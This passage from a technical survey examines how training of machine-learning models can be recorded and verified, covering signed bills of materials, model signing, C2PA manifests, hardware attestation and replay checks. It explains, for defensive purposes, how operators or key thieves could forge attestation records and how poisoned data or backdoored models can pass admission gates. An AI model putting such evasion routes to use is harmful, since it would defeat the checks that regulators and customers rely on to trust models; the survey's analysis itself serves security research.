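A verifier can ask the platform for four checks:

- **The bill of materials:** the platform checks its format and signature, and then the link file that it refers to.
- **The link file alone:** the platform checks the signatures, the layout and the rules about which files each step may use or produce.
- **One file:** the verifier uploads a dataset or model, and the platform compares its hash with the one in the link file.
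- **Everything in storage:** the platform fetches all the files that the link lists and hashes them again.

The first two checks do not cover the copy of the model on the verifier's disk, and the fourth covers only the platform's copies. Someone who got the model from another website therefore needs to use the third check or hash the file locally. Verifiers have the platform's public key, so they can also check the signatures without contacting the platform.

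### Measured overhead

Vandendriessche and colleagues ran their tests on one machine with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor, 32 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. They varied the number of epochs and timed training and generating the bill of materials separately. The figures are means, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Epochs | Training (seconds) | Bill of materials (seconds) | Share of total time |
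|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.110 | 0.392 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 23.865 | 0.352 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.502 | 0.391 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.735 | 0.375 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.817 | 0.383 | 0.2% |

The overhead stays flat because the worker makes the record once, after training, and extra epochs do not enlarge the dataset. File size should matter far more than training length, but this experiment did not vary it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) reports a measurement for a much larger model. Hashing and signing the 2,276 GB of files in Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, took 1,941 seconds (about 32 minutes) on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is very little compared with the time it takes to train such a model.

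### Attacks on the platform

In their abstract, Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. However, their threat evaluation is an argument that goes through classes of attack and the defence against each, with no number of trials or detection rates.

| Attack | Defence | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code inside an uploaded model file | Safe loading in an isolated container | Code that evades the safe loader |
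| A malformed or poisoned dataset | Checks on structure and content | Well-formed data with harmful contents |
| Interference with training | Read-only containers with few privileges | An escape from the container, or a flaw in the web interface |
| Changes to finished files | Hashes, signatures and restricted storage | Forgeries made with a stolen signing key |
| Unauthorised access | Login through Microsoft's Azure service | An intruder with a stolen login; the system raises no alerts |

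Trials by skilled attackers would be much more informative about container escapes and flaws in the interface than about changes to finished files. Testing such changes would add little, because an altered file has a different hash and fails the comparison.

The sequence also has a small gap because, as the paper describes it, the worker hashes the inputs only after training. If something altered the dataset during the run, the record would contain the hash of the altered version. Hashing the inputs before training as well would close the gap.

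### When the platform is the witness

In Barclay and colleagues' AI Scrutineer, a person typed the dataset's name into a notebook, whereas in AIBoMGen the software worker that trained the model also hashed the dataset. A developer who uses AIBoMGen to train on pirated text can't pass it off as licensed text by typing a different name, because the record would contain the pirated file's hash.

The developer could still get around this by training a model on the pirated text outside the platform, uploading it as the starting model, and ordering one epoch on the licensed text. The platform would correctly record the starting model's hash, but the record wouldn't show how the developer made that model. To rule this out, a verifier has to require either random starting weights or a record for the starting model too. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that their record covers only the training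 step, and they leave automatic linking of records to future work.

They also hope that explicit fields in the bill of materials will help with consent and licensing. The platform can observe the training data but not whether the developer has permission to use it, so a "licensed" field would contain the developer's own claim under the platform's signature. Readers might well trust that claim more than they should.

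The verifier now has to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a neutral third-party observer and imagine a government consumer protection agency backing it, but do not analyse what happens if the operator cheats. The operator controls the signing key, the workers, the storage and the four checking services. It could train on one dataset and record the hash of another, or sign a record for a run that never happened, and every check would pass. If a lab runs the platform for its own models, the record is self-asserted again, because the operator and the developer are the same company.

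Most of the paper's suggested improvements protect the platform from outsiders. A hardware security module uses a key without letting anyone copy it, which stops thieves, but the operator can still tell the module to sign. Putting a hash of the worker's code in the record helps only if something other than the worker computes it. Giving each customer organisation its own signing key could make matters worse, because a customer could then sign a record without using the platform at all. The platform would therefore need to add its own signature.

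To catch a dishonest operator, a verifier needs evidence that the operator cannot produce alone. Vandendriessche and colleagues plan to run the worker inside protected hardware, which Atlas, a related project, already uses. Such hardware might also let developers run their own scripts, and few large labs would accept a platform without that option.

### Deciding what to admit

A signed record has an effect only when somebody acts on it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a promotion gate, a program that examines every outside model, dataset or software package before a company's training or deployment systems may use it. The gate allows the item, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and writes an audit record each time.

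The gate uses two groups of claims. Training claims are recorded as in-toto statements and cover a run's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and output hashes. Release claims are recorded in a CycloneDX file and cover what a user needs to know to load the model safely, such as its file format, malware scan results and the permissions the model requires. An AIBoMGen record would supply much of the information for the training claims.

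Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that allows code to run during loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines them, and lists what is missing and how to fix it, for example by repackaging the weights in a safer format. If the company also has a tool for test-loading files in isolation, and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model instead of just quarantining it.

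Their four-page paper presents a design and an evaluation plan but no results. They plan to test the gate on a reproduction of a real attack on PyTorch's dependencies, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a rare trigger sets off). They define coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. A gate that quarantined everything would have 100% coverage, so the false-alarm rate on clean files, which they also plan to measure, will matter as much.

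Backdoors are hard for any such gate to catch. A lab may sign accurate claims about a dataset without knowing that someone has poisoned it, and the backdoored model would then have valid credentials. Tan and colleagues accept that static scanning alone can't fully detect such models.

There is some sign of practical use. In a talk on 6 October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026), two Dell engineers, presented a working pipeline in which a model needs valid attestations to move to the next stage. Their abstract mentions detecting unverified and out-of-order stages but gives no figures.

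### Sigstore and model signing

The gate checks signatures from Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that spares developers from looking after private keys for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain how a publisher uses it for a model:

1. The publisher's computer generates a new key pair.
2. The publisher logs in with an approved identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token.
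3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate tying the new public key to that login, typically for ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the model's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that only accepts additions.
5. Rekor returns a Merkle inclusion proof, which the publisher releases with the model.

The publisher never needs the private key again. An intruder who steals the publisher's login can still sign, but the signature appears in the log, and the publisher can find it by watching for its own name. Users can also confirm that they got the same version as everyone else.

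A model usually comes as many files, including weights, settings and the vocabulary for splitting text. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing these files together. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement, and signs the statement. OMS works with Sigstore but also accepts a company's own certificates and even self-signed ones, which anyone can create under any name. The verifier therefore has to specify whose signature to expect. The sample verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes both the expected identity and the login provider.

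*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS and a rule for using it. Consumers first decide which signers to trust, then believe what those signers validly sign, and lower their trust in any signer they catch in a false claim. This works best when the signer has a reputation to lose and a false claim has a fair chance of being discovered. CoSAI also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

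NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs just before publication, so the signature does not cover the period that worries CoSAI. Meta's Llama 3.1 also has a "signed" badge on its catalogue page, but users check that signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so it identifies the distributor rather than the company that trained the model.

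OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for signing uploads to Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. The site signs each upload automatically under the uploader's identity. Publishers don't have to do anything, which should help adoption. But the site also confirms who the uploader is, so a dishonest operator could sign a model in any user's name. The user could discover this by checking the public log.

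Adoption elsewhere appears low. Hugging Face has long offered a different kind of signing, in which users manage their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of its models used it. No public count of signed models seems to exist for 2026, but in October of that year Sun and Evans still listed unsigned models among the main gaps.

Making signing easier does not guarantee that anyone will verify the signatures. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined about 3,900 GitHub discussions about Sigstore and four similar systems, from November 2021 to November 2025. Problems with command-line tools, policy settings and verification were especially prominent. The discussions show what users struggled with, but not how often verification fails or how many people skip it.

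### Signed weights and the files people run

To fit a model on a laptop, many people run a quantized version instead of the file that the developer signed. Usually someone other than the developer has made this version by rounding the weights to fewer bits, often four. That person can sign the smaller file, but the signature shows only who released it, and it would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

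A verifier could repeat the rounding and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, as of August 2026. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough about the software build to meet their standard for an exact repeat. The format's metadata has no field for this information, but Liu and Tsai also searched the written descriptions. Only 19 named the release of the quantizing software, and none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

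In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied the two missing details, the exact precision for each part of the model and one compiler setting that affects rounding. They then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. A bill of materials could easily include both details, which would extend the chain from the signed weights to the file on the laptop.

### C2PA manifests for models and datasets

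The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of where photos and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the standard to models. The signed record, called a manifest, lists the files used to make something, which C2PA calls "ingredients", and includes a hash of each. A photo can contain its own manifest, but for most models and datasets the manifest is a separate file.

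A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new dataset. A developer can also give each checkpoint a manifest that lists the previous checkpoint and the training data, so that later versions of a model can be traced to a common ancestor. C2PA suggests separate manifests for the training and testing parts of a dataset, and notes that an attacker can poison a model by changing either the content or the order of the data.

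The guidance sometimes overpromises, for example by claiming that a model trained on C2PA-protected data and software can make "secure predictions". A manifest, like any signed record, reveals only changes made after signing. One of the sample manifests also labels a hash as SHA-1, for which researchers have been able to produce collisions since 2017, so anyone copying the sample should use SHA-256 instead.

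### Comparing the formats

All these formats can tie a claim to a key and a file to a hash. They differ more in what surrounds the signature.

| | W3C credential | In-toto and CycloneDX | OMS with Sigstore | C2PA manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer identity | DID or web address | A key the verifier already has | A login that an identity provider confirmed | A signing certificate |
| Withdrawing a claim | Status list | Issue a new record | Issue a new record | Not covered in the AI guidance |
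| Hiding part of the record | Some signing methods allow it | Not in an ordinary signed file | Not in an ordinary signed file | Not covered in the AI guidance |
| Build tooling | General-purpose | Made for software pipelines | Ready-made commands for models | Mostly for media |
| Policy enforcement | Verifier's own rules | Layouts and promotion gates | Expected signer in the verify command | Verifier's own rules |

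The formats identify the issuer differently, which affects security because each relies on other parties who could deceive the verifier. A DID based on a website relies on whoever controls the site. Sigstore relies on the identity provider and the certificate authority, though its public log makes their misconduct easier to spot.

Revocation also matters for security, and Sigstore's ten-minute certificates do not replace it. They limit the use of a stolen key, but they do not help when a claim with a valid signature later proves false. A W3C status list lets the issuer withdraw such a claim. With the other formats, the issuer would have to publish a correction and hope that users see it.

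Selective disclosure also affects security, because a developer can use it to hide awkward facts as well as trade secrets. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more specialised tool, a commitment to the training data that lets a developer prove whether a given item is in the committed set while revealing little else. As with a Merkle root, the commitment doesn't rule out that the developer trained on a different set.

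Build tooling is mainly a convenience, but software that hashes and signs files as it produces them also prevents anyone from changing a value while copying it by hand. Enforcement depends on whether a gate refuses files that fail its checks, and a company could write such a gate for any of the four columns.

The remaining differences affect only interoperability. For example, CycloneDX and SPDX can describe the same dataset, but a program that reads only one of these formats needs a converter to read the other. This is inconvenient and sometimes expensive, but it doesn't help an attacker as long as the program rejects what it can't read.

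W3C credentials are the best choice for lasting claims by outside institutions, such as an auditor's certificate that a lab shows to different customers over several years. In-toto suits the steps inside a pipeline, and CycloneDX is the file to search when a library is found to be faulty. For a public download, OMS with Sigstore requires the least work from both publisher and user. C2PA makes the most sense for image or video collections, whose individual files may already have their own manifests.

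Barclay and colleagues put a bill of materials inside a W3C credential. A platform such as AIBoMGen could do the same with its CycloneDX file, which would make the record revocable. Vandendriessche and colleagues list Sigstore and Rekor as future additions to AIBoMGen, which would anchor each record in a public log.

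## Attestation from protected hardware

A training platform's operator can forge records because it controls the signing key. Some processors can keep such a key out of the operator's reach. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that runs code in memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. The processor can also sign a report identifying the code in the TEE. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere obtains this report and checks it.

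Intel makes two kinds of TEE that appear in training systems. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of one program, called an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. An enclave contains less code for a verifier to inspect, but most training software is easier to run in a virtual machine.

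### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a lab's server is running an agreed training program, and cannot visit the server. The exchange has five steps:

1. The server loads the program into the TEE, and the processor hashes the program's initial memory before running it. The result is the measurement, $\mu$.
2. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a random number $n$ that nobody could have predicted.
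3. The program passes the hardware some data $d$ that depends on the challenge, and the hardware signs a report containing $\mu$ and $d$.
4. The regulator checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the vendor's root key, which the regulator already has.
5. The regulator compares $\mu$ with an approved value, the measurement of a program that somebody has inspected.

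In symbols, the signature on the report is

$$q = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_{\text{chip}},\; \mu \,\|\, v \,\|\, d\big), \qquad d = H(n \,\|\, x)$$

Here $v$ stands for version numbers and settings, and $x$ is any data the program supplies, such as the hash of a trained model. The field for $d$ is small (64 bytes in SGX), so programs usually put a hash there. The regulator also has to read $v$, because one of the settings shows whether the enclave is in debug mode, which lets the rest of the machine read its contents, and an old version number may mean that the chip lacks a security patch.

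Without the challenge, the lab could save a report in March, replace the program in April and send the old report in May. The challenge prevents this because the March report cannot contain a number that the regulator picked in May. But only a verifier present during the run can issue a challenge. A customer who buys the model two years later cannot, so a training record for later readers needs another way to establish its date, such as an anchor in a public log.

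A virtual machine starts in stages, with firmware loading an operating system that then loads applications. TDX therefore also keeps running measurements. Each time a component $c_k$ loads, software adds its hash to the current value:

$$r_{k+1} = H\big(r_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\big)$$

The final value depends on every component and their order. Software can extend the value but cannot set it back while the machine is running, so a component cannot remove its own measurement once it has been recorded.

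The measurement $\mu$ covers the code that the server loaded, but not files that the code reads later, such as a training dataset. The program therefore has to hash the dataset itself and put the result in $x$. A verifier believes that hash because somebody has read the program and found that it hashes the same data it trains on.

### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, applied this procedure to the whole training of small models. Their system runs a Python script inside an SGX enclave. The script trains a model and then has the hardware sign a statement, which they call a proof of training:

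$$\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{att}}\big(\text{PoT},\; h(M),\; h(M_{ar}),\; h(D_{tr}),\; h(T)\big), \qquad M \leftarrow \mathrm{Train}(D_{tr}, M_{ar}, T)$$

The first item is a label. $M$ is the trained model, and $M_{ar}$ is a file describing its architecture (the number and types of its layers). $D_{tr}$ is the training dataset. $T$ is the training configuration, including the learning rate and the number of epochs. The signature binds the four hashes, so nobody can later attach the model to another dataset without invalidating the signature.

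AIBoMGen's link files contain similar hashes, but its operator could sign false ones. With Laminator, the operator has to run the approved script to get a signature from the enclave. Laminator also closes the timing gap in AIBoMGen, whose worker hashes the inputs only after training. Laminator's script hashes each file while reading it into memory, and the training library then uses that copy, so changing the file on disk afterwards doesn't affect the run.

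The formula does not include starting weights, which is an advantage for a model trained from scratch. Laminator's training enclave takes only a dataset, an architecture and a configuration, whereas AIBoMGen accepts an uploaded starting model. As long as the approved script begins from random weights, the developer cannot bring in a model trained elsewhere. Fine-tuning would need a fifth hash, for the base model.

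Duddu and colleagues built the prototype with Gramine, software that lets ordinary Python programs run inside an SGX enclave. Gramine's configuration file lists files as either trusted or allowed. Gramine hashes the trusted files when it builds the enclave and includes those hashes in the measurement. The program can open allowed files without this check. A developer who listed the training script as an allowed file could swap it later without changing the measurement, so whoever approves a measurement also has to read the configuration file.

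#### Experiments and costs

Duddu and colleagues trained six models on US census records, face photographs (UTKFace) and film reviews (IMDB), using a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and 512 GB of memory. Each figure is the mean of five runs, and the shares in the last column are recalculated from the times.

| Model | Parameters | Time without attestation | Time added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
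| Census, small | 12,290 | 10.95 s | 0.035 s | 0.32% |
| Census, large | 308,482 | 11.53 s | 0.024 s | 0.21% |
| UTKFace, small | 9,227,010 | 5.2 h | 1.18 s | 0.006% |
| UTKFace, large | 14,724,162 | 10.7 h | 1.39 s | 0.004% |
| IMDB, small | 920,385 | 30.1 h | 0.126 s | under 0.001% |
| IMDB, large | 1,973,057 | 59.4 h | 0.122 s | under 0.001% |

Producing the signed report took 17 to 30 milliseconds regardless of job size, and hashing accounted for the rest of the overhead. This overhead is tiny because the enclave hashes the files and signs once per run, however long the run lasts.

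These percentages exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the baseline is the same job already running inside one. The larger IMDB model took more than two days to make five passes through 37,500 reviews on a processor with no accelerator. The experiments show that producing the attestation statement adds little overhead, but the largest model has fewer than 15 million parameters, which is too small to predict the resources needed to train a large language model in protected hardware.

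Attesting single answers added much more overhead. Producing a report for each answer increased the time by between 40% and nearly 4,000%, because a small model answers faster than the hardware can produce a report. Duddu and colleagues suggest generating a key pair inside the enclave, having the hardware attest the public key once, and signing each answer with the private key. They list the resulting overheads as 0.17% to 1.17%, but these seem to be ratios with a percent sign added by mistake. In the worst case, signing and hashing added 0.88 milliseconds to a 0.75-millisecond job, an overhead of 117%. For the UTKFace models, nearly all of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the model again for every answer, which a practical system could avoid.

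#### Joining the statements

A proof of training becomes more useful when other statements contain the same hashes. Laminator has an enclave that computes properties of a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it, and another that measures a model's accuracy on a test set. If the statement about the dataset and the proof of training contain the same dataset hash, a verifier learns the proportion of women in the model's training data without seeing the records.

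The verifier also needs a list of which enclaves may attest to which properties. A developer could write an enclave that prints "accuracy: 99%" for any model. The processor would still sign its report, and the measurement in the report would correctly identify the program. Duddu and colleagues built the list into the verifier's software in their prototype, and they suggest that in practice an endorser could certify each enclave.

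The Laminator paper says its system can attest any property that a Python program can compute. The system can't attest where a dataset came from or whether the dataset suits a purpose, so the paper assigns those to certificates from trusted outsiders. The hardware also shows only that a computation ran, not that the program was correct. The paper's example is differential privacy, a technique for limiting what a model reveals about any one person in its data. An attestation can confirm that the developer used an implementation of the technique, but a bug in it may still leak personal details.

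### Atlas

Laminator signs a statement for each separate job. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that follows a model through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, possibly at several companies. It has a program called an attestation client at each stage, which does the following:

1. It hashes every file entering the stage and asks a verification service whether the file matches its approved hash and has an acceptable history.
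2. It checks the TDX virtual machine before the work starts and monitors the work as it runs.
3. It writes a record in the C2PA manifest format, with the hashes of the inputs and outputs and evidence from the TEE.
4. It adds the hash of the record for each verified input, which links the stages together.
5. It signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE and sends it to a public log.

Spoczynski and colleagues built the log by modifying Sigstore's Rekor to check C2PA signatures and hardware measurements before accepting an entry. A verifier first checks who signed the record and whether the files match their approved hashes, then checks the hardware evidence, and finally follows the links back as far as its own policy requires.

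The three technologies address different weaknesses. TDX makes it harder for the company renting out the machines to interfere with a job, while C2PA gives every stage the same format for recording its ingredients. If a company replaces an old record, the log will still contain the original. Atlas would miss the mixing of two datasets before the first monitored stage, because the client would receive only one input file, and the file's hash doesn't show that it was mixed.

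Spoczynski and colleagues connected the prototype to Kubeflow, an open-source tool for running training pipelines, and tested it by fine-tuning a model from the BERT family of language models, which Google introduced in 2018. They report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for generating the manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching earlier results cut it by up to half. In another case study, they used Atlas on a search-ranking program built on two language models of about 2 billion parameters each.

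Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests of Atlas preliminary. The paper has no table of timings and does not give the length or number of the runs, so the 8% is a rough upper figure for one prototype. The figure is also hard to compare with Laminator's results, because Atlas monitors a job throughout, while Laminator mainly hashes at the beginning and end. On how much the protection itself slows computation, they cite a 2024 paper by Chrapek and others, who ran models such as Llama 2 inside SGX and TDX with less than 10% overhead.

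Another shortcut, which matters more for trust, is that the prototype puts the verification service in the same component that writes the records. This simplified the implementation, but a customer who doubts the training company would want to run a separate copy of the verification service.

### Verifiable Compute

EQTY Lab sells Verifiable Compute, a product based on the same kind of hardware. At launch, EQTY Lab (2024) described it as a notary that isolates sensitive AI work and records every data object and piece of code used in training and inference. The product runs in TDX virtual machines and extends the protected area to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 accelerators, whereas Atlas had hardware reports for the processor but not for accelerators.

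The launch announcement gives little detail about how the notary works, but EQTY Lab's developer documentation partly explains it. According to the *API Reference*, programmers mark the functions they want to record. The software then identifies the data and models involved, captures the history of each computation, and gathers signed statements into a manifest. The notary is one of the available signers, and the *Signer* page describes it as a remote service that the program can reach at a web address.

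A verifier would therefore need to know what the notary checks before it signs. If the notary requires a hardware report from the program that sends the statement, the signature is evidence about a computation. If it signs any correctly formatted statement, the signature shows only that a well-protected key was used, and the statement itself could be false.

After the notary has signed, the company anchors the manifest on a public ledger run by Hedera, a partner in the project. Hedera (2024) says that the manifest combines attestations from several TEEs, so that one record can describe a whole pipeline. It adds that when researchers discover a flaw in a processor, verifiers can use the timestamp to separate the attestations made before the discovery from those made afterwards on unpatched machines.

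The ledger prevents someone from using a newly published flaw to forge a report about last year's training run and backdate it. But someone who knew about the flaw before everyone else could have recorded a forged report at the time, and its date in the ledger would be accurate.

#### The MindEye 2 demonstration

A few months after the launch, Tina Morrison, a former US government regulator who joined the company, presented an example record in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. It was for MindEye 2, a research model that reconstructs the pictures people are looking at from their brain scans. The record was a JSON manifest covering training, tuning, benchmarks and inference. It left out the contents of the data and the model, so an auditor could examine the pipeline without receiving the brain scans. A viewer called Lineage Explorer displayed the manifest as a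 graph.

Morrison said that the company had verified the benchmark results without repeating the pipeline, and that the record proved the computations took place on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. The claim about the chips is plausible, because a hardware report carries certificates from their makers. But a report identifies the processor and the code, not the building, so evidence of the location has to come from the cloud company or whoever set up the machine.

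The overhead figure also comes from Morrison, who put Verifiable Compute at only 10% of "the compute asset". This might mean 10% more running time or 10% more money, and the talk included no measurement that would settle which. EQTY Lab (2025) later promised uncompromised performance and lower operating costs for the product on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators. No independent test of any of these claims seems to be public. Intel, NVIDIA and Hedera made supporting statements, but all three companies worked on the product.

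EQTY Lab says that its software checks compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act while a system runs, and can halt the system if a mandatory control fails. Morrison spoke of "rapid compliance". Software can refuse to continue when a required document is missing, but deciding whether a risk assessment is good enough for the Act requires judging its contents. The company's published material cites no regulator or outside auditor who has confirmed that a Verifiable Compute record meets the law.

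#### Its use of W3C credentials

The launch announcement mentions certificates but not W3C credentials, which the company's later code does use. EQTY Lab's open-source library *eqtylab/integrity* (2026) lists support for W3C Verifiable Credentials and has an option to sign with the Verifiable Compute notary. A copy of the code's documentation shows vocabularies for versions 1 and 2 of the W3C data model, along with EQTY Lab's own terms for registering data and computations.

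The design separates a statement about a computation from the credential that attests to it. The statement's identifier is derived from a hash of its contents, and the credential uses that identifier as its subject. Wyman proposed the same kind of identifier for source code.

Lineage Explorer checks these records with code from EQTY Lab's *integrity-js*, a small library for web browsers. One function puts the statement into a standard form, hashes it and compares the result with the identifier. The other confirms that the credential is about that statement and checks the signature against the signer's `did:key` identifier. The library's documentation does not describe either function checking a hardware report. A developer can also sign with an ordinary key stored on a laptop instead of using the notary, and that key has a `did:key` identifier too. The browser checks therefore show only which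 key signed the statement, and the verifier needs a separate hardware report naming that key to confirm that it belongs to protected hardware.

The fixed key behind a `did:key` is also a poor fit for records that the company promises will last for years. Using the credential for a short-lived key, with an anchor to establish its date, would reduce the problem.

The library dates from January 2026, long after Morrison's talk, so it is not evidence that the MindEye 2 manifest contained W3C credentials. However, it does make one remark in the Atlas paper out of date. Spoczynski and colleagues, relying on a 2023 description, wrote that Lineage Explorer lacked cryptographic guarantees of authenticity, but the current version at least checks hashes and signatures.

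### The vendor and the approved code

A verifier who accepts hardware evidence replaces some trust in the operator with trust in the chip's maker. Intel designs the processor, certifies the attestation keys and decides when a machine needs a patch. If Intel certified a key that belonged to no real chip, perhaps under pressure from a government, reports signed with that key would pass verification. No check within the system could expose this, because the chain of certificates ends at Intel's root key.

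Intel says Verifiable Compute customers can choose what it calls independent attestation, in which a verification service, Tiber Trust Authority, checks their reports. The service operates separately from EQTY Lab and the customer's cloud company, but it is also an Intel product, so a customer who worries about Intel gains nothing by using it.

A measurement alone doesn't show what a program does. Before it can be approved, somebody has to read the source code, build the program and obtain the same hash. Laminator's measurement covers Python, PyTorch and every other trusted file, which is far more code than one auditor can read closely. Each update also produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve.

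The cloud company usually supplies some of the software in a virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google builds the firmware for its protected virtual machines with private tools, from source code that differs from the public version. An outsider therefore cannot rebuild the firmware and compare the hashes, so a customer who accepts Google's measurement has to trust Google about what the firmware does.

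A similar problem arises when a lab wants to keep its training code secret. The lab could show the code privately to an auditor, who would issue a revocable credential linking the measurement to a description such as "trains only on the listed files". The hardware would then show only that the audited program is running, and any claim about what that program does would depend on the quality of the audit.

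### Accelerators and links between machines

Large models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, and a TEE in the main processor doesn't automatically protect the work sent to them. If the accelerator is unprotected, someone who controls the machine may be able to change the results as they come back. The main processor's report would still be valid, because the code in the TEE has not changed.

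NVIDIA's H100 addresses this with a protected mode and its own report. A verifier then has to check certificates from both NVIDIA and Intel and confirm that the two reports concern parts of the same machine. Duddu and colleagues planned to add the H100 to Laminator, and Spoczynski and colleagues still listed accelerator attestation as a difficulty in 2025. A slower alternative, used by the earlier system Slalom, is to let an ordinary GPU do the heavy arithmetic while the TEE checks its answers cryptographically.

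The number of reports grows with the number of machines. The sample credential in the first section lists 512 accelerators. With eight to a server, the run would use 64 servers, and a verifier would need 64 reports from virtual machines and 512 from accelerators, or 576 in all. The reports would also have to show that the run used no other machines and that all of these worked on the same job.

Throughout training, each server uses its own share of the data to compute gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights change. The servers then combine their gradients to update the model. If one of the 64 servers had no protection, a lab could use it to compute gradients from an undeclared dataset. The other 63 would include those gradients in their updates and still produce valid reports.

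To prevent this, each server would have to check the reports of the other servers, refuse to connect to any without an approved measurement, and encrypt its connections with keys that exist only inside the TEEs. The approved program would have to enforce these rules, so that its measurement covered them. Spoczynski and colleagues leave such training to future work. Neither their prototype nor Laminator shows that hardware attestation works for a frontier-scale run, which may use many thousands of accelerators.

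### Stolen attestation keys

All of these systems assume that a chip's attestation key never leaves the chip. Attackers have broken that assumption more than once. Duddu and colleagues cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack by Jo Van Bulck and others that extracted SGX keys using only software. Intel issued patches for it, but attacks by people with physical access to the machine are harder to deal with. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack of this kind that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They also reported that an attacker could use such keys to make AI work appear to be running on protected NVIDIA accelerators when it was not.

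Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to defend against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. That position makes sense for the customers these products mainly serve. A hospital renting machines from a large cloud company worries about intruders and other tenants, and the cloud company has locks and guards, as well as a reputation to protect.

It is much less reassuring for evidence about training. A lab that owns its data centre has unlimited physical access to the machines, and may also have the strongest reason to forge their reports. Duddu and colleagues treat the operator as untrusted but rely on the hardware maker to keep attestation keys safe. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. The makers exclude them too, so whoever runs the building must keep attackers away from the hardware, and that may be the party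 under suspicion.

A verifier cannot detect the theft from the signature. The check is a calculation with three inputs,

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{chip}},\; \text{report},\; q) \rightarrow \text{valid or invalid}$$

and none of them records where the signing took place. Anyone with the private key can do the same arithmetic as the chip. The vendor's certificate stays valid because it vouches for the public key, which has not changed. A thief can write the approved measurement into the report, along with any dataset hash, and can answer a fresh challenge by signing it. All five steps of remote attestation then succeed, even though the approved program may never have run.

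Once a vendor knows which key has leaked, it can revoke that key's certificate. Until then, detecting a forged report requires evidence from outside the report. A public log might expose a thief if the same chip seemed to be running a thousand jobs at once, but a lab that forged one report for its own model would leave no such pattern.

Evidence about who has custody of the machine would help more. The essay on the Ethereum forum describes Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a particular chip is in a cloud company's data centre. Cloud companies could supply this evidence themselves, but according to the essay, Google's attestation for TDX and SEV-SNP carries no real endorsement from Google as the operator. A customer can tell that Intel made the chip, but not whether it is in Google's building or the lab's. For training records, a regulator could require labs to use machines in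 a building that someone else controls, or send inspectors to seal the servers before the run and examine the seals afterwards.

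## Checking recorded training steps by replay

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker's key can repeat part of the training and check whether the resulting weights match the developer's record. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, so in replay schemes the developer logs the run and someone repeats only a sample of the logged steps.

### Proof-of-learning

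Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the idea to settle two kinds of dispute. Two parties may both claim to have trained the same model, or a company may pay others to do part of its training and wonder whether they did the work. The developer's log has four parts:

- the weights after every $k$-th step
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of each batch
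- the settings, such as the learning rate

The developer encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, so a thief who later copies the model can't claim to have published a log first.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, give a compact definition of a valid log. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights before step $i$, $x_i$ the batch for that step, and $g$ the rule that updates the weights. The log is valid if, for every $i$,

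$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\; g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

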